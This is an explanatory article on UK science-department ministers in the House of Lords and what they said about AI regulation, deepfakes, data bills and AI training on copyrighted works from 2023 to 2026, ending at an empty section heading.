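# UK science department ministers in the House of Lords and what they said about AI, 2023–2026

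## Who the ministers were and how the House of Lords questions them

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the UK ministry responsible for AI policy from February 2023 to July 2026. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, formed it from parts of the business and culture departments. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 general election, and Andy Burnham abolished it when he became prime minister on 20 July 2026. Most of its ministers sat in the House of Commons, the elected chamber of Parliament. Four sat in the House of Lords, the unelected chamber, whose members (peers) revise bills and question the government. The four were Viscount Camrose for the Conservatives, then Lord Vallance, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch and Baroness Lloyd of Effra for Labour.

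### Why a department needs a minister in each House

MPs and peers can speak only in their own chamber, so a department whose ministers were all MPs would have nobody to answer peers or steer its bills through the Lords. Every department therefore has at least one Lords minister, usually a junior one, according to *Ministers in the Lords*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank.

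As a result, the work is shared unevenly. In the Institute for Government's example, only one of the Home Office's seven ministers is a peer, so that minister must be ready to speak on everything the other six run. Lord O'Shaughnessy, a former Lords minister, told the Institute that few people appreciate how much parliamentary work this means "because you're on your own". Baroness Stowell, another former minister, recalled that her audience often included the world's leading authority on the subject under discussion.

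Peers address their questions to "His Majesty's Government", and ministers decide among themselves who will reply, under the rules in *Statements, questions and motions*, a chapter of the House of Lords' procedural handbook. The reply may come from a whip. The Lords Whips' *Government Whips in the House of Lords* explains that Lords whips answer questions, respond to debates and take bills through the House, and have the same constitutional position as departmental ministers, whereas Commons whips mostly manage their own party.

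### The four ministers and the change of July 2024

The dates below come from the government biographies *Viscount Camrose*, *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch* and *Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE*, and from UK Parliament's page *Lord Vallance of Balham*. A secretary of state heads the department, followed in rank by ministers of state and then parliamentary under-secretaries.

| Minister | Party | Rank | Time at DSIT | Brief |
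|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viscount Camrose | Conservative | Parliamentary under-secretary | 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024 | AI and intellectual property |
| Lord Vallance of Balham | Labour | Minister of state; also at the energy department from 6 September 2025 | 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026 | Science, research and innovation; nuclear added in September 2025 |
| Baroness Jones of Whitchurch | Labour | Parliamentary under-secretary, jointly with the business department; also a whip | 9 July 2024 to 7 September 2025 | Future digital economy and online safety |
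| Baroness Lloyd of Effra | Labour | Parliamentary under-secretary; also at the business department and a whip until 12 June 2026 | 11 September 2025 to 22 July 2026 | Digital economy, including cyber security, telecoms and space |

Camrose was responsible for the AI policy he defended, though as a junior minister he needed his secretary of state's agreement. On 16 January 2025, after the election, his fellow Conservative Lord Markham told the House that Camrose had "kicked off" the work behind Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford's programme for spreading the use of AI. Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes Hansard, the official record of debates, reproduces the speech in *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

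Under Labour the AI brief went to MPs, first Feryal Clark and then, from September 2025, Kanishka Narayan. Vallance had been the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Keir Starmer gave him a peerage so that he could serve as a minister, as Times Higher Education's *Sir Patrick Vallance joins Labour government as science minister* (2024) reported. His first list of duties, *Minister of State for Science, Research and Innovation*, includes space science and semiconductors but not AI policy. Jones's duties came closest to AI policy. She had been a peer since 2006 and had spoken for Labour on science and technology while Camrose was the minister. *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for the Future Digital Economy and Online Safety* lists her as responsible for online safety, "tech policy" and the National Data Library. When Lloyd replaced her, online safety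 passed to Narayan, who was already responsible for AI, intellectual property and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most capable AI models. Lloyd's list of duties, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for Digital Economy)*, also omits AI.

On 11 February 2025, Vallance and Clark, the AI minister, each answered written questions on the other's subject because only one of them could answer in each House. UK Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a log of written answers, lists Vallance's reply to Baroness Bonham-Carter on AI and copyright. It also lists Clark's replies to MPs on research into bile duct cancer and liver cancer, which belonged to Vallance's side of the department.

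Peers interested in AI were therefore arguing with a minister who could pass on their views but did not write the policy. Vallance had more influence than this suggests, since he knew the science better than most of his questioners and outranked both Clark and Narayan while they held the AI brief at DSIT. Even so, in the debate of 16 January 2025, Markham asked whether the minister in front of him would be the one to deliver the plan, and offered his full support if so (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan Debate*, 2025).

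Sometimes the person who answered for DSIT was not one of its ministers. Lord Leong was a government whip from 11 July 2024 to 12 June 2026, according to his official biography, *Lord Leong CBE*. On 22 January 2026 he replied when Lord Pitkeathley asked whether the country was ready for the risks and opportunities of rapidly advancing AI, and pointed to the Action Plan and the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He had also stood in for the department on 21 October 2025, the day after an outage at Amazon Web Services, as Parallel Parliament's *Space Debris* page records. Lloyd was new at the time, having taken office on 11 September and entered the Lords on 13 October, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Baroness Lloyd of Effra*. For the month between those dates, much of it recess, Vallance was the only DSIT minister with a seat there.

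### What peers can get out of a minister

From Monday to Thursday, business opens with 40 minutes of oral questions, divided equally among four questions. The minister gives a first answer of about 75 words, and other peers then ask supplementary questions of no more than two points each. Peers enter a ballot four weeks ahead, so most of these questions cannot be about recent news, but on three days a week the fourth slot goes to a topical question chosen in a later ballot. On 26 March 2026, for example, Lord Holmes of Richmond asked what legislation the government planned for its AI growth lab, a proposed scheme for testing AI products under relaxed rules, and Lloyd replied (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers must answer follow-up questions in public without having seen them beforehand, but there is no vote at the end, and the rules allow ministers to restate existing policy throughout.

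A peer can submit a private notice question about an urgent matter on the morning of a sitting. If the Lord Speaker, who chairs the House, decides it is urgent enough, a minister must answer questions on it for 15 minutes that day.

A question for short debate allows more argument. Peers speak on a single question for an hour or ninety minutes, and the minister closes with a speech long enough to answer their points. The House does not vote. The peer who asked the question has no right of reply, so any point the minister skips goes unanswered unless the minister promises a letter.

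Written questions suit requests for facts and figures. The House of Lords expects an answer within ten working days and does not normally allow holding replies, but the government may decline a question that would cost more than £850 to answer. By convention, each peer may table up to six written questions a day. The Senior Deputy Speaker, who oversees much of the House's internal business, defended this convention in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026). A written answer puts the government's position on the record, so peers can quote it later. If the answer is evasive, the peer has to table another question and wait again.

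Select committees, small cross-party groups that hold inquiries, have time to pursue a point, and they are where peers can question the MPs who run a policy. On 3 March 2026 the Lords Science and Technology Committee took evidence from Liz Kendall, the secretary of state and an MP, alongside Vallance. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) lists Baroness Jones, by then out of office, among the members present. Commons committees also question ministers who are peers, and Vallance answered 76 questions from MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Commons committees have no formal power to summon a peer, although ministers very rarely refuse. A committee can publish its criticism and expect a written response from the government, but the government can reject every recommendation.

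Bills give peers more power, because they can vote to change the text. When a government bill such as the Data (Use and Access) Bill reaches the Lords, the minister has to respond to many amendments, often to the people who drafted them. If the government loses a vote on an amendment, the peers' wording goes into the bill, though the government can then ask its Commons majority to remove it. A private member's bill, introduced by a member who is not a minister, has much less force. Lord Holmes used one to propose a law on AI, and the minister had to say in the debate whether the government supported it and why. Such bills rarely become law without government backing. Any unfinished ones fall when the parliamentary session ends, usually after about a year, according to the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024).

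If the two Houses disagree about a bill, it passes back and forth until they agree on one text, a stage known as ping-pong. This is peers' best chance of winning a concession, because a government bill falls at the end of the session unless ministers arrange to carry it over, and a government short of time may prefer to bargain. But because peers are unelected, they usually give way after a few rounds. If a Lords amendment would involve public money, MPs may reject it on grounds of financial privilege and give no other reason. By convention, peers do not then send back an amendment that MPs could reject on the same grounds, so the minister can defeat the proposal without winning the argument on its merits.

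### The end of DSIT

Burnham split the department's work three ways. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, with a new AI taskforce close to the prime minister. Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

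Responsibility for AI was split between departments. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the business department also took on AI adoption and frontier technologies, while the government's in-house AI incubator went to the culture department. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the Lords, defended the principle behind the split in a written statement, which Ball quotes, saying that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy".

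Vallance left the government. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) records Narayan's promotion to minister of state for AI, a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend Cabinet. Lloyd became minister for space, cyber and regulatory reform, with joint posts in the business and culture departments. She had given up her earlier business post and her whip's duties only in June, in the previous round of appointments, which also made Leong a business minister (*Ministerial appointments*, 2026). Lloyd's listed duties now include taking science and innovation bills through the Lords, but again not AI. The Westminster Brief archive shows her in committee on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in September 2026.

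Within a day, on 21 July, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked a private notice question about what the abolition would mean for four bodies, including the AI Security Institute (he used its old name, the AI Safety Institute) and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. The Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026) gives the wording and names Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, of the Cabinet Office, as the minister replying. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported that one peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time" and another warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI". Anderson answered that the government should not treat science and technology "as an isolated issue". Days later, in the same reshuffle, she was given a post in the Northern Ireland Office, and Baroness Twycross, already a culture minister, joined the Cabinet Office.

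The critics had a reasonable case about coordination. Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, points out that Narayan's responsibilities are split between two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service. Dunlop conceded that DSIT had at first struggled for influence in Whitehall, but thought the government should back it because it was starting to establish itself. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was less hostile to abolishing DSIT and saw merit in spreading the subject across government. But she complained that a fortnight had passed without a detailed statement of what abolition would mean in practice, and Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* reports that she asked when ministers' portfolios would be final.

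In autumn 2026 a Labour peer, Lord Nagaraju, asked whether the House's procedures were keeping up with AI, and whether its Procedure and Privileges Committee would pilot a regular question slot on it. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, the Senior Deputy Speaker, replied on 14 October that the committee had no such plans, though it would consider proposals from peers. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records his reasoning that topical questions, private notice questions and written questions already let peers raise fast-moving issues. They do, but peers must win a ballot to ask a topical question and persuade the Lord Speaker to allow a private notice question. A regular slot would have made a minister answer on AI at fixed intervals, whether or not it was in the news.

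## The online safety and data bills and the dispute over AI and copyright

Between 2023 and 2025, peers had the chance to add rules about AI to three government bills. They argued longest over copyright. Peers defeated the government five times while trying to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on, and in the end obtained a promise of a report.

### Online safety and deepfakes

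The Online Safety Bill was already in the Lords when Sunak created DSIT in February 2023. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, a culture minister, had opened the first full debate on 1 February. He continued to lead on the bill for the government after DSIT took over the policy, and Camrose supported him. The bill became law that October. It requires social media and search companies to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it.

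These duties cover AI-generated content on the platforms as well as content made by people, as Camrose (2024) explained in a letter to peers on 8 May 2024. He wrote that it was already a crime to share, without consent, a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person) that showed someone in an intimate state. Other deepfakes could fall under existing offences of fraud, foreign interference or false communication. The law did not yet cover making sexual deepfakes, and Camrose said the government would deal with that in its Criminal Justice Bill. That bill fell at the 2024 election, and the offence became law through Labour's data bill.

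Some peers wanted to go further and put duties on the companies that develop deepfake software and the cloud providers that host it. Camrose refused, arguing that companies would have to cut off customers on mere suspicion and might suppress lawful speech to be safe. He added that nobody had shown a way to detect or label AI content at scale, and that many labels were easy to remove. These problems were a good reason not to rely on labels, but a weaker reason to impose no duties on the software's makers.

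The Online Safety Act covered chatbots only in part. As passed, it treated a bot as a user if the bot interacted with other users' content and the platform did not control it, so the Act's duties covered such a bot's posts on a social network. A private conversation with a company's own chatbot involves no other user, so most such conversations fell outside the Act.

### Automated decisions in the two data bills

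Camrose's letter was about the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have loosened the privacy rules that Britain inherited from the EU. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. It allows them only if the person has explicitly agreed, a contract requires them or another law permits them. The bill would have made them generally lawful unless they relied on sensitive data such as health records, though people would have had the right to learn of the decision, contest it and ask for a human to step in.

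Camrose also defended the bill's lighter rules on risk assessment. Kidron, a crossbench (non-party) peer who campaigns on children's safety online, had written to him with concerns about them. He accepted that the bill removed some detailed requirements, but said organisations would still have to assess any high-risk use of personal data, and that this would very likely include large-scale or invasive uses of children's data. He planned to meet peers before the bill's next stage. Two weeks after his letter, Sunak called a general election, and the bill fell when the session ended.

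Labour revived much of it as the Data (Use and Access) Bill. When Jones presented the new bill on 19 November 2024, she thanked Camrose for his earlier work and told peers that she had dropped the measures "watering down the accountability framework", as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024) records. She kept the Conservative approach to automated decisions. She said that firms did not know when Article 22 allowed them to automate, and that some added token human involvement to get round it. Under the bill, human involvement would count only if it was meaningful. Jones presented the change mainly as a clarification, but acknowledged that the technology would be available "in more circumstances". The rules became section 80 of the Act.

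Peers had more success in questioning a clause on scientific research, for which the rules on reusing personal data are looser. Viscount Colville, another crossbencher, feared that AI companies would call their product development research, and he proposed a stricter definition. Vallance replied on 12 May 2025 that the bill would not make anything count as scientific research that did not count already, and that a new legal test would burden scientists with bureaucracy (Westminster Brief's text of the debate omits the speakers' names). The Lords backed Colville, but the Commons overturned the change. A week later Colville settled for an assurance from Jones that the bill did not give blanket approval for training AI on personal data and calling it research. Such assurances carry some weight because courts may consider ministers' statements when an Act's wording is unclear.

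### How the copyright dispute began

Developers train large AI models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. On 4 June 2025, Jones gave the government's view of the law in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). She said that anyone who copies a protected work to train a model needs a licence unless an exception applies, but that if the copying happens abroad, that country's law applies instead. She also called the law complex and disputed.

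While Camrose was minister for AI and intellectual property, the Conservatives set up a working group of AI companies and creative businesses to reach an agreement on copyright, but it failed to produce one. According to Westminster Brief, MPs were still arguing on 10 June 2025 about why the group had failed. Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, said the Conservatives had cancelled it, and a select committee chair replied that the AI companies had walked away.

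In opposition, Jones sided with the creative industries. When Kidron proposed a copyright amendment to an earlier bill in January 2024, Jones hoped the bill would deliver the "long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek". Kidron read those words back to her in June 2025, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* shows. Jones was more guarded in office. When Lord Stevenson, a Labour colleague, asked her in November 2024 what would happen to companies whose work AI developers were taking without payment, she said ministers were working on it and would announce more in due course.

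A month later the government opened a consultation on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, creating a broad text and data mining exception, and creating that exception with an opt-out for copyright owners. The exception would let developers copy protected works for training without a licence. The government preferred the opt-out version, which would have left it to creators to object.

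Kidron responded with amendments to the data bill that together would have created a full disclosure regime with enforcement. The Lords voted 145 to 126 for the first of them on 28 January 2025, but the Commons removed them. The government replaced them with a duty on itself to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within 12 months of the bill becoming law.

### Why Kidron wanted disclosure and ministers refused

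Kidron wanted AI developers to disclose what they had copied, and did not ask for new rights. She told the Lords on 12 May that copyright law was clear enough, but "what you cannot see you cannot enforce". Authors who do not know that a developer has copied their books have no basis for suing or asking for a fee. Lord Black, deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, expected that developers who had to declare what they had taken would mostly negotiate licences to avoid being sued. Kidron also said the matter was urgent because the copying was going on while ministers consulted.

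Jones answered that the bill did not change copyright law and was the wrong vehicle for doing so. She said transparency depended on decisions about licensing, payment, technical standards and enforcement, and that the government had consulted on all of them. On 19 May she said that regulating one of these issues before reading some 11,500 responses would be "piecemeal" and would limit the options on the others. She also said Britain could not act as though AI development stopped at its borders. Lord Tarassenko, who had founded two AI companies, pointed out that the Guardian's owner had already reached a deal with OpenAI without any change in the law.

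The argument that the bill was the wrong place for copyright rules was weak. The government had itself put copyright clauses into the bill, and on 7 May it added copyright and AI to the bill's official title, as TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) records. The objection to piecemeal rules was stronger, because someone had to decide how detailed the disclosures should be and who would enforce them. But a Conservative supporter of Kidron replied that copyright owners would need transparency whether the government chose an opt-in or an opt-out. Transparency would have been largely useless to them only under a broad exception with no opt-out, which the government did not favour.

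Vallance had also given Kidron's side an argument for disclosing training data that went beyond copyright. A crossbencher reminded the House that, in answer to an oral question the week before, Vallance had accepted that without transparency about a model's training data, finding its strengths and weaknesses takes extensive testing.

Kidron's amendments covered AI services with significant numbers of British users, wherever the company was based. But if a developer had copied a novel in California, the author might learn of it from the disclosure and still have to sue under American law.

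### Five defeats and two uses of financial privilege

The Lords figures in the table come from UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) and its companion records. The Commons figures come from TheyWorkForYou and Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that tracks votes in Parliament.

| Lords vote, 2025 | What peers demanded | For and against | What the Commons did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | A full disclosure regime with enforcement | 145–126 | Removed it and added the report and impact assessment |
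| 12 May | Regulations on disclosure within 12 months | 272–125 | Rejected it on 14 May, 294–168, citing financial privilege |
| 19 May | Draft regulations within six months of the government's report | 289–118 | Rejected it on 22 May, 195–124, citing financial privilege |
| 2 June | A statement and a draft bill within three months of the report | 242–116 | Rejected it on 3 June, 317–185, as unnecessary and inappropriate |
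| 4 June | The same draft bill again | 221–116 | Rejected it on 10 June, 303–189, and offered concessions |

Kidron asked for less as the rounds of ping-pong went on. After the Commons rejected her amendment of 12 May on grounds of financial privilege, she returned a week later with a version that left enforcement to the government's discretion and required rules only after the government had published its report. This met much of the complaint about prejudging the consultation, because ministers could finish their work before writing the rules, but they would not accept an obligation to write them. Jones also argued that the new version would take 18 months to have any effect and so would be no quicker than the government's own plan.

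The Commons claimed financial privilege again. Kidron then asked only for a ministerial statement and a draft bill, and this time MPs had to give a substantive reason for objecting. They said it was inappropriate to require the secretary of state to publish draft legislation by a fixed date.

Camrose, now speaking for the Conservative opposition, voted with Kidron on 12 May. He also proposed that the government's report should cover works used abroad and a digital watermark to identify licensed content. A week later he still thought ministers were wrong but said that the King's government must be carried on, and on 2 June he told peers that the opposition could not engage in "protracted ping-pong". But 83 Conservatives voted with Kidron on 4 June, according to UK Parliament.

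Jones made three new offers on 2 June. The government would publish its report in nine months instead of 12, add sections on models trained overseas and on enforcement, and update Parliament if it had not finished after six months. Kidron complained that she was hearing of these for the first time in the chamber and that they were "not profound or significant". Jones also repeated Kyle's regret that the government had seemed to take a side by naming a preferred option.

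On 4 June Jones put the offers forward as amendments and warned peers that insisting on their own could collapse the whole bill, including its help for parents seeking a dead child's data, its deepfake offences and its savings for the NHS. Lord Wallace of Tankerness, a Liberal Democrat, replied that the Commons could still propose an alternative, and MPs did so six days later. But Kidron had already promised to accept whatever the Commons decided, so ministers knew they could send back the same offers and expect them to pass.

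### The concessions of 11 June and a corrected answer

The bill came back on 11 June with those offers written into it. Since 2 June, the government had added little apart from an informal working group of MPs and peers. Kidron called the timing of the debate and the amendments "process and nonsense" (Parallel Parliament, *Commons Amendments*, 2025). Jones insisted that the government had compromised many times, but said it could not prejudge the outcome of its consultation.

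Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, made one last attempt with an amendment that would have written a duty to disclose directly into copyright law, with an exemption for works the developer had licensed. Copyright owners would have enforced the duty through the courts, so it was hard to claim that it would cost public money. Jones told him that another defeat would not change the government's position, and Berkeley withdrew the amendment without a vote.

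Before he did so, Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, asked why ministers would not at least take a power to make rules later, without any obligation to use it. Jones replied that "the powers we already have are sufficient" for the government to make regulations once it had finished its work. This was wrong. Jones (2025) admitted in a letter to Forsyth on 16 June that no Act gave ministers a specific power to regulate on transparency. She wrote that she had meant the government could bring a new bill to Parliament, and she apologised for the confusion.

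Forsyth had asked for a way to act without starting again, but the corrected answer offered only the option of proposing a bill, which a government always has. Ministers had already refused what he wanted on 22 May, when they rejected Kidron's proposal for regulations. The mistake probably did not decide the outcome, since neither Kidron nor Berkeley wanted another vote. But peers let the bill pass believing that ministers could make rules quickly, and they could no longer amend it by the time Jones corrected herself. The bill became law on 19 June, three days after her correction.

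### What the government concluded in March 2026

The government published its progress statement on 15 December 2025 and its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. Most of the 11,520 responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and most respondents rejected the exception with an opt-out. Creators thought opting out would be impractical, while some AI developers and researchers thought the plan was stricter than the rules in competing countries. Ministers said in the report that they no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out.

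The government did not choose an alternative, and said it would not reform copyright law until it was confident that the changes would serve both the economy and creators. It had found no consensus, and little firm evidence that looser rules would bring much AI investment to Britain. It also wanted to see how court cases in the United States and new transparency rules in the EU turned out. For now, it would not intervene in the licensing market.

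Ministers agreed with Kidron that greater transparency about training data would help owners assert their rights, but they did not accept her solution. They proposed to work with industry on best practice, which might inform a future law. Jones had told peers on 11 June 2025 that the report would contain proposals to put transparency, enforcement and payment in place, but it contained plans for more evidence, monitoring and voluntary standards. The government's caution about the economics was reasonable, but waiting for the report has so far left creators without a remedy, as Kidron's supporters had warned it would.

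In August 2026 the government responded to Phelan's petition for compulsory disclosure, *Protect creators' rights*, by pointing to a review of how creators can control their work, which would look at best practice on transparency. Ministers had still not published the review by 13 October, when Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask when they would. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, because she could not tell after DSIT was abolished.

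## What ministers said about giving AI its own law

Jones had told peers that the data bill was the wrong place for copyright rules. A law on AI was the obvious alternative, but neither government introduced one. Conservative ministers said it was too early. At the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models. It then spent a year preparing to consult on them and gradually stopped mentioning them.

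### Camrose and the white paper

The Conservative government set out its policy in a white paper (a statement of government plans) in March 2023. The paper listed five principles, including safety, transparency, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields without a new law. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medicines, and the financial regulators with AI in banking. Under this approach, called point-of-use regulation, the rules cover what people do with AI, and no regulator oversees the models themselves.

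Camrose defended the approach to the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee on 28 November 2023. The committee's *Large language models* (2023) records him saying that the government had no "philosophical objection of any kind" to legislation but wanted evidence first. He said that evidence did not yet exist anywhere in the world for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Safety Institute, then about a month old, would gather it, and the largest AI companies had voluntarily agreed to hand over their models for testing. He set no timetable but suspected there would "inevitably come a point" when both regulators and companies faced binding requirements.

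The Bishop of Leeds was not reassured, saying that regulators had told the committee both that they could handle whatever was coming and that they had no idea what it was. He asked what would happen to a company that refused to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that the company might be breaking an existing rule, and that if it was not, its refusal would be "a piece of evidence" for regulating quickly. Under that plan, the government would legislate only after a company had refused. One of Camrose's officials, Lizzie Greenhalgh, made the better argument that voluntary agreements allowed the institute to start testing straight away, whereas legislation would take a while.

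Camrose also admitted that the white paper's tone had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety", though he denied that its content had.

### Lord Holmes's bill and the argument for waiting

Six days before that hearing, Lord Holmes, a Conservative backbencher, had introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. He took peers through it clause by clause on 22 March 2024, in a speech printed in Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024). The bill would have:

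- created an AI authority to check whether existing regulators and laws covered AI, and to identify gaps;
- written principles into law, many of them taken from the white paper;
- provided for sandboxes, in which firms try out products on real customers under a regulator's supervision;
- required organisations using AI to make someone responsible for its safe and ethical use;
- required labels on goods and services that involved AI, and reports to the authority on any third-party data or intellectual property used;
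- obliged the authority to engage the public, and allowed for offences and fines through later regulations.

Holmes said the authority would not be a "huge, cumbersome regulator". His main example of a gap was a job applicant rejected by an AI system, who might never learn that AI was involved. He asked where such a person could complain. Another Conservative said he had searched the white paper for a list of regulators and what they regulate, but found none. In education alone he counted a government department and three other bodies, and he wondered which of them was looking at the use of AI for marking or home tuition.

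Camrose's reply is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). He accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on the most capable systems, once it understood the risks. But he said a law made too soon could be "ineffective against the risks", disproportionate or quickly out of date. Instead, he offered a co-ordinating team inside DSIT, £10 million to build up regulators' skills, and letters asking key regulators to publish their AI plans by 30 April. He also expected that ministers would later have to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the white paper's principles.

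Camrose's warning that the law would become outdated was a good argument against some parts of the bill. A labelling duty, for instance, might have committed firms to an unproven method that soon failed. Holmes had not proposed detailed safety limits for frontier models, which would have been even harder to write. The core of his bill was an authority to look for gaps in regulation and a set of principles that the government had already adopted. If those principles were flexible enough for regulators to apply to changing technology, they would not have become outdated any faster in an Act. Camrose's argument about cost was stronger. The bill defined AI broadly, so many firms would have had to work out what the duty to have a responsible officer meant for them, even though Holmes said that a start-up need not hire anyone for the role.

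Holmes asked what ministers would know in 12 months that they did not know already. On his main example, AI in recruitment, they learned very little. When he raised it again in July 2025 and June 2026, neither Vallance nor Lloyd named a regulator responsible for it. Data protection law gives rejected applicants some rights over fully automated decisions, so they have slightly more recourse than Holmes suggested. But the gap he described was unrelated to how fast models were improving, and waiting did not help to close it.

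The bill skipped its committee stage, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, and had its last Lords debate on 10 May 2024. Camrose said regulators had published their plans and four of them had opened a joint advice service for AI firms. He did not rule out a future law, but the government would not support this one. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, said Sunak had set out to lead the world and the government was losing momentum. Camrose disagreed and said there was "a real advantage to waiting for the right moment". Peers passed the bill and sent it to the Commons, where it fell when Sunak called the election less than two weeks later.

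### Labour's promise

Lord Leong, speaking for Labour in that last debate, said his party would "urgently introduce binding regulation". He also said it welcomed the principles behind Holmes's bill, as Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* shows. Labour's manifesto then promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the commitment in the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the laws ministers plan for the session.

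Labour promised a narrower law than Holmes's bill. It would have bound a handful of developers, whatever their models were later used for. Holmes was mostly concerned with everyday uses such as recruitment and lending, and with gaps between the regulators that oversee them. Labour ministers therefore did not break their manifesto promise when they rejected a single AI regulator.

Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025. By then, according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*, the government had put AI regulation "very firmly on the back burner". This time the bill never reached a second reading, so no minister had to reply to it, and it fell when the session ended in spring 2026.

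### How the answers changed

Ministers repeatedly said that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use, but what they added to this changed over time. Vallance gave all three of the summer 2025 answers below, although Jones's duties included "tech policy".

| Date | Who answered | On regulating AI in general | On a new AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | Vallance, in writing | Existing regulators should oversee the "vast majority" of systems at point of use | Proposals on advanced AI in development, with a public consultation "in due course" |
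| 14 July 2025 | Vallance, in writing | The same, for "most AI systems" | No mention |
| 21 July 2025 | Vallance, in the chamber | The same, for "most AI systems" | Consultation in preparation on a bill covering AI generally |
| 17 November 2025 | Lloyd, in the chamber | AI is "already regulated", with a "context-specific" approach | No speculation about future sessions |
| 4 June 2026 | Lloyd, in Grand Committee | Regulators should oversee "most AI systems" at the point of use | A bill on testing products, but none on AI models |
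| 16 July 2026 | The minister, in the chamber | "Context-specific regulation" is best | "We will legislate where we need to" |

In the June 2025 answer, published by UK Parliament, Vallance followed the sentence about point of use by saying that advanced AI posed distinct risks and that the government was developing legislative proposals for it. A week later a peer asked specifically whether existing rules were sufficient for advanced AI systems. Vallance's reply of 14 July, also published by UK Parliament, was about most AI systems and did not mention the proposals or the consultation.

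Vallance had not dropped the plan. On 21 July he told Holmes that the government was preparing a consultation on AI legislation and, according to UK Parliament, defended the delay for several minutes. Lord Clement-Jones quoted the secretary of state's February warning that criminals and hostile states were already misusing AI, and asked why ministers were not moving faster. Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent, but said "it would be very wrong to try to rush this". Viscount Colville complained that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without the safety report it had promised under a voluntary agreement, and asked whether that strengthened the case for requiring safety testing by law. Vallance answered with a fair account of the AI Security Institute's work with companies, but did not address what Colville had said about a company breaking a voluntary promise.

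Camrose, now in opposition, asked about the EU's AI Act, which more than 150 European businesses wanted to pause. He also asked whether Labour was still as keen to align with the EU as it had been before the election. Vallance said that Britain preferred to work through existing regulators, but added, "We are now looking at an AI Bill that would go across". This sounded broader than the manifesto promise, and closer to what Holmes wanted. When a peer later asked whether the consultation would appear in September, Vallance said only that "it will not be September", according to Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025).

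Lloyd was more guarded on 17 November. Holmes asked when the consultation would be published and when a bill would follow. She replied that the government did "not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" and could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025). She promised to keep Parliament informed about "any consultations". Ministers often decline to discuss the next session's bills, but she also gave no date for the consultation, which needed no place in the legislative programme and which Vallance had said in July was on its way. Later in the exchange, a peer praised Britain for avoiding a law like the EU's, which he blamed for a 20% fall in new AI companies in the EU. Lloyd called this "an extremely good point", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*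 (2025).

Leong's change of position was even clearer. On 22 January 2026, speaking for the government, he said that existing regulators would apply "cross-cutting principles such as safety, fairness and transparency", in an answer reproduced by UK Parliament. Camrose had defended much the same arrangement in March 2024, citing the same three principles. After the election, Camrose changed his position on AI regulation much less than Leong did, though he did change sides on copyright.

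DSIT eventually consulted on relaxing AI rules. Emran Mian, its senior civil servant, told peers on 3 March 2026 that a paper on the proposed AI growth lab had asked companies where regulation "may be getting in the way of your growth" (Science and Technology Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). In May a new King's Speech announced a regulating for growth bill but no bill on AI models. The new session's programme was now public, so Lloyd's reason for not discussing it no longer applied.

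### The debate of 4 June 2026

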